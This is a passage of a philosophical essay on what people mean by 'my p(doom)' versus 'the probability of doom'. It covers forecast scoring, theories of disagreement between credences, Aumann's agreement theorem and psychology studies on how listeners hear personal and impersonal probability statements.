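When Ana says "it's only my p(doom)", she withdraws the claim that Ben was contradicting with "No, it's far lower". His "how do you know?" no longer applies either, if he was asking how she knows that the probability is 20 percent. Ennis describes the same effect in an argument about a horse race. Two people disagree when one says the horse will probably win and the other says it probably won't. If they restate their opinions as degrees of belief of 0.9 and 0.1, each can accept everything the other says.

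Ben's other challenges still apply. Doubts about Ana's sincerity and self-knowledge become more damaging, because they now bear on whether her only claim is true. She still has to deal with the 90 percent. Ben can still ask what justifies her credence, even if she no longer claims that the evidence supports it. His point about dogs was an objection to her reasons for being worried, and changing the subject to herself doesn't improve those reasons. If she thinks he has a point, she should lower her p(doom), and if not, she should say why.

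The retreat can still be a fair clarification. Perhaps Ben thought she was quoting an official estimate or a calculation, and she wants to correct him. Perhaps somebody had asked everyone for their p(doom), and she carelessly answered in the impersonal form. She may also have decided that she can't defend the figure to other people and doesn't want them to rely on it.

How Ana goes on to use the number usually shows whether she was clarifying or evading. If she says that laboratories should stop training large models because the risk is 20 percent, she is relying on the claim she just declined to defend. Her confidence gives Ben no reason to want anything stopped unless it is good evidence about AI. If she thinks it is, perhaps because she has studied the subject for ten years, she is presenting herself as an expert, and Ben may ask about her training, her methods and her past forecasts.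 She can't reasonably refuse to discuss whether her opinion deserves weight if she expects him to give it any.

Ben can be evasive in the same way. If he says that 2 percent is only his own opinion, but then says that Ana's proposals are out of proportion to the risk, he should give her an argument for the 2 percent.

Ana would be more informative if she weakened the claim, for example by saying "I can't defend 20, but I think anything below 5 is too low." Ben would then know what she is still prepared to argue for, and could continue to disagree with it. A speaker may also hedge for reasons that have little to do with doubt. Botting imagines someone who is satisfied that the speed of light is constant but says only that it "probably" is, because a miscalculation is always possible and they don't want to be quoted. An AI researcher may say "it's just my p(doom)" because they fear a headline,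 even though they are as sure of the figure as anyone could be.

At the extreme, a qualification protects the speaker from error by making the statement useless. Toulmin (2003) opens the chapter *Probability* with a passage from Eleanor Farjeon's childhood memoir. Her eldest brother, as a small boy, was so afraid of saying anything false that he added "perhaps" to every sentence. When his mother called "Is that you, Harry?", he answered "Yes, Mama—perhaps."

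### What one outcome can show

Ben might suggest that they wait and see who was right. One standard way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, Ana scores 0.2² = 0.04 and Ben scores 0.02² = 0.0004.

Ben's score is a hundred times smaller, which sounds like a crushing victory. But on a scale from 0 to 1 both scores are excellent, and someone who had said 0 percent without thinking about it would have beaten them both. To find out how strongly the outcome supports one figure over the other, one has to compare how probable each figure made it. Ben gave survival a probability of 0.98 and Ana gave it 0.80. The *likelihood ratio* is therefore

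0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225,

or about 1.2 to 1 in Ben's favor. An observer who began evenly divided between the two figures should end up about 55 percent confident in Ben's. Getting to 20 to 1 would take 15 independent planets like ours, all of which survived. A single uneventful decade would shift the observer even less than the whole period to 2100, so Ben can't make much of the fact that nothing terrible has happened yet.

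If there is a catastrophe, Ana scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and Ben scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604, both poor scores. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.02, or 10 to 1 in Ana's favor, so the evenly divided observer should become about 91 percent confident in her figure. This is much stronger evidence for Ana's figure than survival would be for Ben's, but there may be no survivors to consider it.

Squared-error scoring also stops rewarding honesty if nobody is left to collect the scores after a catastrophe. Normally, forecasters minimize their expected error by reporting what they believe. Ana, whose credence is 20 percent, expects a squared error of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 if she reports it, and about 0.19 if she copies Ben's 2 percent. But if forecasts are scored only when no catastrophe happens, the best forecast is always 0 percent. A prize for accuracy about catastrophe would therefore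 reward people for denying the risk, whatever they believed.

Neither a catastrophe nor its absence would falsify the credence reports. Ana was 20 percent confident in 2026, and that will still be true whatever happens.

### Track records

People judge other forecasts by looking at many of them. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if the events she gives 20 percent happen about 20 percent of the time, and likewise for her other figures. Suppose Ana has given 20 percent to a hundred unrelated events. If she is well calibrated, usually between 12 and 28 of them will happen. If only three have happened, Ben can tell her that she exaggerates. This challenges her grounds, and it works equally well against both of her sentences, because her credences produced the record.

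Many forecasts can also show which of two people is more accurate when one forecast would barely do so. Suppose Ana assigned a probability of 20 percent to each of a hundred independent events, and Ben assigned 2 percent. If two of the events happened, the likelihood ratio would favor Ben by more than 4 million to 1.

Calibration alone doesn't show much skill. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The average squared error is a stricter test because it also depends on how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones.

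A good forecasting record would give Ben some reason to take Ana's p(doom) seriously, but it would have to come from questions that can be resolved, such as who will win an election or what AI systems will be able to do next year. Skill at those may not carry over to an unprecedented event that could be decades away. A hundred forecasts about AI may also provide much less evidence than they seem to, if most of them depend on the same assumption about how fast the technology will improve. Small probabilities like Ben's are particularly hard to check. Even if 2 percent is exactly right for each of a hundred independent events, there is about a 13 percent chance that none of them will happen. His record would then look the same as that of someone who said 2 percent each time but should have said 0.2 percent.

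Ana and Ben could learn more from an earlier event on which their views differ. Ana's 20 percent probability of doom depends on whether today's training methods will still work on much more capable systems. Suppose a laboratory plans to test this next year, and Ana gives a 60 percent probability to the methods failing while Ben gives 20 percent. A failure would favor Ana's forecast by 0.6 / 0.2, or 3 to 1, and a success would favor Ben's by 0.8 / 0.4, or 2 to 1. Either result would favor one forecast of the test more strongly than survival to 2100 could favor one forecast of doom. But Ben could keep his 2 percent probability of doom even after a failure, if he had always assumed that people would notice it and fix it in time.

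## If each person reports only a credence, do they still disagree?

Suppose Ana says "my p(doom) is 20 percent", Ben says "mine is 2 percent", and both are telling the truth. Their reports are compatible because each is about a different person. The same would be true if they reported their temperatures as 38 and 37 degrees, and nobody would call that a disagreement. Yet most people would say that Ana and Ben disagree about AI.

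Unlike their temperatures, their credences are both about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. If they still disagree, the conflict must be between their credences, not between the sentences that report them. The conflict is easiest to see when they have to decide something together.

### Voting on a precaution

Suppose doom would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a proposed law would remove the risk completely but cause a certain loss of 100 units. At Ana's credence, the expected loss without the law is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 units, so she should support it. At Ben's credence, it is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units, so he should oppose it. Both calculations are the same whether they say "my p(doom)" or "the probability of doom".

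Ana and Ben would vote differently only if the law cost between 2 and 20 percent of the loss. Both should support a law that costs 1 percent of the loss and oppose one that costs 30 percent. This also assumes that they value the outcomes alike. Ana's brother might share her 20 percent credence but care less about people who haven't been born yet, and so put the loss at only 400 units. His expected loss would be 80 units, so he would vote with Ben against a law that costs 100.

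Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, calls this kind of conflict a *disagreement in attitude*, in which one person favors something that the other opposes or favors less, and each wants to change the other's attitude. For example, two people planning dinner together disagree in attitude if one wants to go to a restaurant that the other dislikes. Stevenson distinguishes this from a *disagreement in belief*, in which two people believe things that can't both be true. Calling both kinds disagreements seems to fit ordinary usage. According to *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree*, people who aren't philosophers also describe clashes of intention as disagreements.

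Stevenson separates disagreeing in attitude from disagreeing *about* attitudes. Two people who dispute whether most voters will favor a tax have conflicting beliefs about the voters' attitudes, but they may feel the same way about the tax themselves. As he puts it, people can have opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds. Ana and Ben would disagree about a credence if Ben doubted that Ana was really 20 percent confident. One of them would deny the other's credence report only in a disagreement of that kind, which they don't have.

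But a credence is not an attitude in Stevenson's sense, because it isn't for or against anything. Ana and Ben are both against doom. If the law cost only 1 percent of the loss, they would have the same attitude to it, but their credences would still be 20 and 2 percent. So Stevenson's account explains their quarrel over the law better than it explains the difference in credence that caused the quarrel.

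His requirement that neither person be content to leave the other alone also looks too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* discusses the philosopher Michael Ridge's objection that two people can disagree without knowing that the other exists. The entry answers that *being in* disagreement is a state, while *having* a disagreement is an activity, and that Stevenson was mainly interested in the activity. This distinction helps with Ana's retreat to "my p(doom)". If she and Ben exchange credence reports and then change the subject, they may still be in disagreement even though they have stopped having one.

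### What one person could not coherently think

*Disagreement as Interpersonal Incoherence* (Worsnip, 2019) offers an account that applies directly to credences. Roughly, two people disagree if it would be incoherent for one person to hold both of their attitudes at the same time. Nobody can coherently be both 20 percent and 2 percent confident of the same outcome, so Ana and Ben disagree. Nobody can have a temperature of both 38 and 37 degrees either, but that is physically impossible, not incoherent. The account also covers the law, since one person couldn't coherently intend to vote both for and against it.

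Incoherence between two people need not be a fault in either of them, although it can cost them money. Suppose Ana gives a 60 percent probability that today's training methods will fail the laboratory's planned test, and Ben gives 20 percent. A bookmaker could buy from Ben, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if the methods fail, and sell Ana an identical ticket for $50. Ana and Ben would both be pleased with the price. Whatever the result, the bookmaker gains $20 and Ana and Ben together lose $20. It would be foolish for one person to make both trades. But Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree with the philosopher David Christensen that there is no general rational pressure on one person's credences to fit another's. Ana and Ben can therefore disagree without either being obliged to change their credence merely to match the other's.

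Worsnip's rough definition needs some restriction. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, imagines Jane, who says that Mars has two moons, and June, her counterpart in another possible world, who denies it. One person couldn't coherently hold both opinions, but Jane and June don't disagree, because each is talking about her own world, and Mars may have three moons in June's. Ana and Ben are in the same world and thinking about the same century, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

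### How far apart are 20 percent and 2 percent?

Palmira argues in *Disagreement, Credences, and Outright Belief* that two people disagree if one person's attitude being accurate would make the other's inaccurate. Credences can be more or less accurate, so disagreement between them comes in degrees.

In Palmira's example, Marc is 60 percent confident that it is raining in Barcelona and Lucy is 90 percent confident. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01 if it is raining, and 0.36 and 0.81 if it isn't. These errors differ by 0.15 if it is raining and by 0.45 if it isn't, but how much two people disagree shouldn't depend on whether it is raining. Palmira therefore takes square roots first, which gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 if it is raining and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if it isn't. This is the gap between their credences. When the gap is tiny, as between 25 and 26 percent, Palmira thinks it is partly a matter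 of stipulation whether to call it a real disagreement.

By this measure Ana and Ben disagree by 0.18, as much as two people at 50 and 68 percent, even though Ana's figure is ten times Ben's. The gap measures the range of precautions they would vote differently on, which are those that cost between 2 and 20 percent of the loss. It doesn't measure how much evidence Ben would need to reach Ana's figure. His odds of doom are 1 to 49 and hers are 1 to 4, so he would need evidence that is 49/4, or about 12, times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Someone at 50 percent could get to 68 percent with evidence only about twice as likely.

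How strongly people *feel* that they disagree may depend on more than the gap between their credences. Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo, in *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, asked 238 American adults to rate statements about science, religion, politics or morality on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The participants then saw the ratings of invented characters and judged how much they disagreed with each. The gap between the two ratings helped to predict these judgments, but the predictions were much better when they also included how extreme the participant's own opinion was. If this carries over to p(doom), Ben, who is almost certain that there will be no catastrophe, may feel a stronger disagreement with Ana than she feels with him.

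### The problem of lost disagreement

*Disagreement without belief* (Shemmer 2021) describes the position of some philosophers that all disagreement consists of conflicting beliefs, and that people whose other attitudes clash disagree only derivatively. Ana and Ben both expect the world to survive, so it isn't obvious which of their beliefs conflict. But if a credence is a belief about a probability, as Buchanan and Dogramaci hold, then Ana's belief that the probability of doom is 20 percent conflicts with Ben's belief that it is 2 percent.

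The conflict disappears again if each belief is only about what that person's own evidence supports, because Ana and Ben could both be right. MacFarlane compares this to one person saying "My name is John" and another saying "My name is not John", who don't disagree because each is talking about their own name. Philosophers call this the problem of *lost disagreement*.

The objection is serious because people do contradict one another's probability claims on the basis of new evidence. MacFarlane imagines telling you that some thieves are likely to be in Mexico by now. You have just heard that somebody saw them heading north towards Oregon, so you reply that it isn't likely. You may admit that it was likely given what he knew, but you would still contradict him, and he would naturally take the claim back. Your contradiction and his retraction make no sense if he was only saying what his own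 information supported. If unhedged probability claims only reported what the speaker's information supported, Ana would have gained nothing by retreating to "my p(doom)", because Ben couldn't have contradicted her original claim either.

One way to restore the disagreement is to say that such claims depend on the evidence of everyone in the conversation. This works for the thieves, but not for a case from MacFarlane in which two research groups that have never heard of each other investigate an epidemic. One concludes that it is likely to have spread from birds. The other, with different evidence, concludes that this isn't likely and that it probably came from spores in the soil. If somebody later brings the groups together, they will agree that their results conflict, though they weren't in a conversation when they reached them. Two AI companies that separately publish very different estimates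 of the same risk would be in the same position.

MacFarlane's own solution is that two people disagree if there is no single standpoint from which both of their opinions are accurate. He admits that this isn't a complete definition, but it handles the epidemic, and Buchanan and Dogramaci apply the same idea to credences. No single body of evidence makes the probability of doom both 20 and 2 percent. On this view, the two credence *reports* can both be true but the beliefs they report can't, which answers the original puzzle.

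Ana and Ben might still wonder what they are arguing about if nobody's standpoint is the correct one. MacFarlane raises this worry about matters of taste. If you say "apples are delicious", I can answer "no, they're bland", but I can't sensibly answer "no" if you say that apples please your taste buds. People who used only the second kind of sentence would have far fewer arguments. He suggests that these arguments are useful because controversy is uncomfortable and so pushes people towards a shared standpoint. When they are discussing how likely something is, they also have an obvious interest in learning from others who know more. If he is right, Ana and Ben give up something useful when they switch to "my p(doom)", since neither has to account for the other's figure. They also have more to argue about than people with different tastes, because one person can enjoy apples that another dislikes,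 while doom would happen to both Ana and Ben or to neither.

### Moss's two demigods

Moss uses an imaginary case to argue that disagreements in credence aren't disagreements over propositions. Two demigods believe exactly the same propositions but have different credences about whether it will rain. They may even have the same evidence and agree on which credences it supports, yet they still disagree about rain.

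Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that whether the case can happen as Moss describes it depends on what counts as a proposition. If contents whose truth depends on a body of evidence don't count, they can accept Moss's description. If such contents do count, the case can't happen as she describes it, because the demigod who thinks that rain is likely believes a proposition that the other doesn't, namely that rain is likely. Moss can't simply insist that the two have the same beliefs, because that is what is in dispute.

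This is a fair defense, though it doesn't show that Moss is wrong. It also leaves a question about demigods who agree on what the evidence supports. Buchanan and Dogramaci can allow for them, because they distinguish believing that rain is likely from believing that it is likely *on one's evidence*. The two beliefs ought to match, and a person who knows what their evidence is but holds one belief without the other is irrational. So Ana and Ben could agree on every fact about AI, and on how strongly those facts support doom, and still disagree. They would disagree because one of them hasn't managed to believe what the evidence supports, and more argument about AI wouldn't help them much.

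### What Ben can learn from Ana's figure

Ben accepts that Ana is 20 percent confident of doom. If he thinks she is well informed, this fact about her is also evidence about AI, and he may have to change his own credence.

Suppose Ana and Ben both started at 5 percent, and each then found private evidence that moved Ana to 20 percent and Ben to 2 percent. Suppose also that the two pieces of evidence are independent, in the sense that someone who already knew whether doom was coming could learn nothing more about one piece from the other. The calculation is simplest in odds.

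- The shared starting point of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, or 1/19.
- Ana's 20 percent is odds of 1/4, so her evidence multiplied the odds by (1/4) ÷ (1/19) = 19/4, or 4.75.
- Ben's 2 percent is odds of 1/49, so his evidence multiplied them by (1/49) ÷ (1/19) = 19/49, or about 0.39.

Someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the starting odds by both numbers:

1/19 × 19/4 × 19/49 = 19/196.

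Odds of 19 to 196 equal a probability of 19/215, or about 8.8 percent. Once Ana and Ben exchange their figures, both should move to 8.8 percent, even if neither reveals their private evidence. An employee who can't reveal a company's test results could in principle convey their strength by sharing a credence.

The answer depends heavily on where they started, and it is not the average of the two figures, 11 percent. If they had both started at 10 percent, figures of 20 and 2 should bring them to about 4.4 percent, because Ana's evidence would have been weaker and Ben's stronger. The combined figure can also be higher than either of theirs. If both had started at 5 percent and independently reached 20, they should move to about 54 percent after hearing each other.

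In real conversations, people seldom know where others started or whether their evidence is independent. If Ana and Ben both moved to 20 percent because they read the same report, they would count it twice by jumping to 54. They would also be double counting if one of them had already adjusted their figure in deference to the other. Ben has nothing to learn about doom from Carla, whose 20 percent isn't based on any evidence. But he can't reasonably stay at 2 percent merely because Ana describes her figure as her own. To stay there, he has to think he can learn nothing new about doom from her credence.

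### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, people like Ana and Ben can't knowingly go on disagreeing. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities, and each updates them correctly on their own private evidence. Suppose also that their resulting credences in some event are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows *that*, and so on without end. Then the two credences must be equal. The standard version of the theorem also assumes that each person knows what kinds of evidence the other might have received.

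The idea behind the theorem is that keeping your credence after hearing someone else's gives them information about your evidence. If Ben hears Ana's 20 percent and stays at 2 percent, she learns that his evidence is strong enough to keep him there despite hers, so she has a reason to lower her credence. If she lowers it only a little, he learns something about her evidence. They can stop only when neither can learn anything more from the other's figure.

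Two people who report the same credence may still have evidence that would change each other's minds. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each person sees a different one, and they consider whether the coins match. Each is 50 percent confident that they do, and learns nothing from hearing the other say the same. They could settle the question by telling each other what they saw.

Several of Aumann's assumptions fail in debates about AI. One is that people start with the same probabilities. Some begin by expecting that engineers will learn to control whatever they build, while others expect that a more intelligent species will usually dominate a less intelligent one. If Ana started at 20 percent and Ben at 2, and neither has learned anything relevant since, neither gets new evidence from hearing the other's figure.

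The theorem also assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from their evidence. Much of the argument about AI is over what follows from facts that both sides accept, such as how companies train their systems. Ana may have to explain her reasoning to Ben before he sees how strong it is, and she can't do that by reporting only a number.

People's credences also aren't common knowledge. People round their figures, give them without much thought, or tell friends one figure and journalists another. The dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* argues, more generally, that common knowledge isn't important in explaining social behavior. Ana and Ben could get closer to common knowledge of their credences by talking frankly for an afternoon, but the lack of a shared starting point and the difficulty of the reasoning are harder to fix.

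Without these assumptions, Ana and Ben might not end up agreeing, but they may still have reason to move closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a brother and sister who remember the family piano in different rooms. Learning what the other remembers gives each a reason to doubt their own memory, though neither has proved anything. *Conciliationism* is the view that learning of a disagreement with someone who seems equally well placed to judge should often make you substantially less confident. How far Ana should move depends on whether she considers Ben her equal on this subject, and they may disagree about that too.

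### When there was no disagreement to begin with

Two people may give different figures because they are answering different questions. Suppose Dora says 20 percent and Emil says 2. If she means the probability of doom by 2100 and he means the probability within the next seven years, they may agree, since a constant annual risk that adds up to 20 percent by 2100 comes to about 2 percent over seven years. Or she may mean the probability of doom *if* companies build AI that is far more capable than people, while he means the probability overall. If both give a 10 percent probability to companies building it, and think that only such AI could cause doom, then her 20 percent implies his 2 percent, because 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Or she may be giving an independent impression and he an all-things-considered credence, in which case they should each give both before concluding that they disagree.

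Differences over the word "doom" are harder to clear up. Members of one internet forum argued about whether it includes *permanent disempowerment*, in which people survive but AI systems hold most of the power and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. One member argued that if AI systems left the Solar System to humanity and took the billions of other galaxies within reach, this would clearly meet Bostrom's definition, though many people wouldn't call it doom. Somebody could therefore put the probability of doom at 20 percent and that of an existential catastrophe at more than 90 percent.

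Others on the forum disagreed. One thought keeping the Solar System would be a good outcome. Another said that most people judge the future by comparing it with the present, so they don't feel the loss of galaxies they never had. A third pointed out that AI systems also originate on Earth, so a universe full of them might not meet Bostrom's definition. The member who had started the argument concluded that "doom" was a hopeless term, and recommended that people say what they think about permanent disempowerment whenever they give a figure.

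Giving a separate figure for each outcome helps show whether people disagree. Suppose Dora and Emil both give 2 percent to extinction and 18 percent to disempowerment without extinction. Dora counts both as doom, so she puts the probability of doom at 20 percent, while Emil counts only extinction and puts it at 2 percent. Once they give a figure for each outcome, they will find that their credences match. Ana and Ben should try this too, because although they have agreed to talk about existential catastrophes, they may not have noticed that they differ on whether disempowerment counts as one.

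Dora and Emil might still vote differently on the law. If Emil thinks people could live happily under the rule of AI systems, he won't want to give up much to prevent it, whereas Dora may think it nearly as bad as extinction. They would then disagree in attitude without differing in credence. Their dispute would be about what kind of future is worth having, though their figures made it look like one about what AI will do.

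### Can both of them be rational?

Suppose Ana and Ben have defined their terms and shared all their evidence, but their credences are still 20 and 2 percent. They might conclude that both credences are rational given that evidence. Levinstein (2015), in *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity*, defines *permissivism* as the view that a body of evidence sometimes has more than one rational response. Christensen, in *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity*, states the opposing view, *uniqueness*, as the principle that there is at most one maximally rational response to any given total evidence.

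Permissivism is plausible for doom, where the evidence is thin and people must weigh very different kinds of argument. If it is true, Ana can regard Ben's 2 percent as entirely reasonable and still disagree with him. One person couldn't coherently hold both credences, and Ana and Ben should still vote differently on the law. Each also expects the other's figure to have the larger squared error. Ben, for example, expects about 0.02 from his own figure and about 0.05 from Ana's.

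Buchanan and Dogramaci assume that a proposition never has two evidential probabilities on the same evidence. They say this doesn't commit them to uniqueness, because it rules out only a radical kind of permissivism, on which the chance of rain at one place and time could be both 10 percent and 25 percent. Permissivists usually claim only that two people can rationally hold different opinions, not that both opinions are correct. Buchanan and Dogramaci also point out that you can tell someone an event is likely without calling them irrational for thinking it unlikely. Ben can tell Ana that the probability of doom is 2 percent without calling her irrational. Kokotajlo did call people with low figures unreasonable. If permissivism is true of doom, he might have to withdraw that accusation, but he could keep his 70 percent and go on arguing for it.

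It is less clear that Ana can comfortably stay at 20 percent once she believes that 2 percent is just as rational. Levinstein argues that, contrary to popular opinion, permissivism supports at least a moderate form of conciliationism. He also raises the worry that permissivism is unstable, because it seems to collapse into uniqueness given a plausible principle about deferring to rational opinions. Ana could answer that her own figure has the smaller expected error, but she can only calculate that from the credence Ben disputes, and Ben can make the same argument from his own credence.

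## How do listeners take the personal and the impersonal wording?

Philosophers mostly rely on their own sense of what sentences like Ana's convey, but psychologists have tested how ordinary people use and understand similar sentences. Some of their results bear on whether retreating to "my p(doom)" makes any difference to listeners. The experiments are about football, rain and business decisions, so applying them to AI takes some care.

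### Uncertainty in the mind and in the world

The research grew out of *Variants of Uncertainty*, a 1982 essay by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They distinguished *internal* uncertainty, which people attribute to their own minds, from *external* uncertainty, which they attribute to the world. Your uncertainty about whether you got a quiz question right is internal, while your uncertainty about whether the home team will win on Saturday is external. Kahneman and Tversky suggested telling the two apart by asking whether it is more natural to say "my probability is" or "the probability is", which is almost exactly the contrast between Ana's two sentences. But Fox and Ülkümen (2017) point out in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)* that Kahneman and Tversky relied on readers' intuitions and had no evidence that people talk this way.

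Internal and external uncertainty resemble credence and chance, but they describe what people attribute their uncertainty to, and people can be wrong about that. For example, fans may think they are unsure who will win a match because it could go either way, when somebody has already bribed the referee.

Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, divide uncertainty differently, into *epistemic* and *aleatory*. Epistemic uncertainty is about things a person could in principle know, such as whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile. Aleatory uncertainty is about random things, such as whether a fair coin will land heads at least once in two tosses. Most events involve some of each. The result of a football match, for example, depends partly on how good the teams are and partly on the weather and the players' moods.

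They found that people tend to say "I'm 80 percent sure" when their uncertainty is mainly epistemic and "I think there's an 80 percent chance" when it is mainly aleatory. The pattern appeared in two years of *New York Times* articles, and again when they asked people which sentence sounded more natural. Listeners took "sure" to mean that the speaker had thought about the particular case and had a feeling of knowing the answer, and "chance" to mean that the speaker had considered how often such things happen. The wording also affected people's own estimates when they filled in the number themselves. They relied more on a feeling of knowing for "I am __% sure" and more on frequencies for "I think there is a __% chance". If this holds for AI, Ana might give a different figure depending on whether Ben asks how sure she is of doom or what the chance of doom is.

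Both kinds of sentence in these experiments were personal, since one began with "I'm" and the other with "I think". Ülkümen and colleagues chose this wording deliberately, and wrote that the difference between "my probability" and "the probability" deserved its own investigation.

### "There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain"

The psychologists Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen (2016) reported five experiments in *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*. Two compared "I am X% certain" with "It is X% certain", two compared "I am X% certain" with "There is an X% probability", and one used all three wordings.

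The best-known result comes from *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017), in which participants judged how high a stated percentage had to be to justify recommending a new treatment to a patient. They required about 69 percent when the wording was personal but only 60 percent when it was impersonal. Advice about revising for an exam produced the same pattern.

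One explanation is that people discount a personal figure because the speaker may have missed something. Another is that people use bigger numbers with "I am certain". In a football experiment, participants filled in the number they thought most appropriate, and the average was 57 in "I am __% certain" but 45 in "It is __% certain". "I am 69 percent certain" may therefore express the same opinion as "there is a 60 percent probability". In that case, listeners who want a higher personal figure trust the speaker no less.

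In one experiment, speakers who used the impersonal wording seemed more knowledgeable to listeners, but in two other experiments there was no significant difference.

### The dispute over what "I" tells a listener

Fox and Ülkümen objected that most of these experiments changed two things at once. "There is a 60% probability" drops the "I" from "I am 60% certain" and also replaces "certain" with "probability", and either change might affect the listener. Some of the experiments changed only the pronoun, but none changed only "certain" to "probability". Løhre and Teigen had suggested that the pronoun was perhaps the more important change, but Fox and Ülkümen replied that nobody could know this without varying each separately.

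They then did so. They asked 192 people recruited online to rate eight sentences, all of which gave rain tomorrow a probability of 80 percent. One rating ran from 1, for the speaker's own subjective opinion, to 4, for objective facts, computation or consensus. These were the averages:

| Word used | Personal wording | Impersonal wording |
|---|---|---|
| certain | "I am 80% certain": 2.22 | "It is 80% certain": 3.04 |
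| sure | "I am 80% sure": 2.08 | "It is 80% sure": 2.89 |
| probability | "I think there is an 80% probability": 2.01 | "There is an 80% probability": 3.12 |
| chance | "I'd say there is an 80% chance": 1.81 | "There is an 80% chance": 3.01 |

The impersonal sentences scored about a point higher, while "certain" and "sure" scored about the same as "probability" and "chance". For the other rating, participants judged whether the speaker seemed to be thinking about the current signs of rain or about how often it rains after signs like these. "Probability" and "chance" moved the average 0.13 points towards frequencies, and the pronoun had no detectable effect. Fox and Ülkümen concluded that the pronoun affects how subjective a statement sounds, and the choice between "certain" and "probability" affects what kind of uncertainty people hear in it.

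The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second half is less certain. The question was hard for people who had never thought about it, and the measure barely detected the effect of "probability", at 0.13 points on a four-point scale, so it could easily have missed an effect of "I".

According to Juanchich and colleagues' summary, Løhre and Teigen's reply, *Expressing (un)certainty in no uncertain terms* (2017), agreed that "I" makes a statement sound subjective, but argued that this is because it shows who or what is uncertain. They also objected that comparing "I think there is an 80% probability" with "there is an 80% probability" is unfair, because the first expresses uncertainty twice. That may be why the gaps are larger in the bottom two rows of the table. But "I am 80% certain" and "It is 80% certain" still differ by 0.82 points, though they are equally simple.

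If the pronoun "my" does mark a kind of uncertainty, listeners would take "the probability of doom is 20 percent" to mean that the outcome is not yet determined, and "my p(doom) is 20 percent" to mean that Ana is missing some knowledge. Ana thinks both are true, since she doesn't know whether the chance of doom is 5 or 35 percent. If the pronoun is only a loose cue, she can use either sentence to express both kinds of uncertainty, and her listeners will learn little more from the wording than that one sentence sounds more like an opinion.

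### When people say "I am" and when they say "it is"

Speakers' choices suggest that the wording is only a loose cue to the kind of uncertainty they mean. In Juanchich and colleagues' first experiment, 212 people, mostly Americans, chose between sentences beginning "I am" and "It is". About half chose "I am" for the roll of a die, and about half chose it for whether a drug was harmful, even though dice are the standard example of randomness and a drug's harmfulness is a matter of fact. The probability of the outcome made more difference. For die rolls, 61 percent chose "I am" when the probability was 83 percent, but only 40 percent did when it was 50 percent.

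A second experiment seems to point the other way. The researchers gave 131 students at a Norwegian university pairs of sentences and asked which sounded more natural. For established facts, such as whether Lithuania is south of Latvia, the students chose "I am" 88 percent of the time. The figure fell to 64 percent for future events, such as the result of Sweden's next match against Denmark, and to 37 percent for things nobody can find out, such as whether Robin Hood really lived. Juanchich and colleagues take this as evidence that the pronoun marks where the uncertainty comes from.

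But there is nothing random about whether Robin Hood lived. A simpler explanation is that people hear "it is uncertain" as "nobody knows". It would be strange to say that it is uncertain whether Lithuania is south of Latvia when anyone can look at a map. If this is right, the impersonal wording comes naturally for doom because nobody knows what will happen, and speakers who use it needn't have any view about chance. Ana's impersonal claim would then be about other people's evidence as well as her own, and she may not be able to defend that.

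### Who seems to know more?

In Juanchich and colleagues' third experiment, 256 native French speakers read three predictions about German football by a man called Leo, whom a survey had supposedly picked at random. Leo said either "I am" or "it is" "very uncertain", "not certain" or "almost certain" that a team would win. The pronoun made no difference to how probable participants thought a win was. But they found the "it is" predictions more informative and thought them more likely to be based on statistics. They also thought Leo more knowledgeable when he said "it is", though only in the two stronger predictions, and the overall difference was not significant.

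Expertise seems to reverse this. In the fourth experiment, 81 psychology students in Birmingham read predictions by a man called Miro. Some students learned that he had watched every match for five years, and others that he had seen a few matches five years ago. The expert seemed more knowledgeable when he said "I am", and the novice when he said "it is". Unpublished experiments from 1997 by Fox and the psychologist Bertram Malle had found something similar. Most people preferred to follow advice worded as "I am 95% sure" from a professor and as "I believe there is a 95% chance" from an undergraduate, though both of these wordings are personal.

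This makes sense if people value an expert's personal judgment but want a novice to pass on facts from other sources. It could also explain the mixed results in 2016, if participants differed in how expert they imagined the speakers to be. But the Birmingham experiment had only about 20 students for each combination of pronoun and expertise, so the reversal should be tested with a larger sample.

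If this holds up, it matters for people like Carla, the engineer whom a television presenter introduced as an AI expert. Viewers who heard her say "my p(doom)" would take her no less seriously, and might think she knew more, because they would mistake a persistent mood for an expert's considered judgment.

The evidence on betting is weaker. The Birmingham students were somewhat more willing to bet when an expert said "I am" and when a novice said "it is", but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The pronoun's effect on willingness to bet also differed between strong and weak predictions, but the paper describes the direction of this effect in two incompatible ways. The pronoun made no difference to how much the students would blame Miro if somebody followed his prediction and lost money. Løhre and Teigen suggested in 2016 that the personal wording makes speakers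 more accountable for what they say.

### Leaders who admit that they are uncertain

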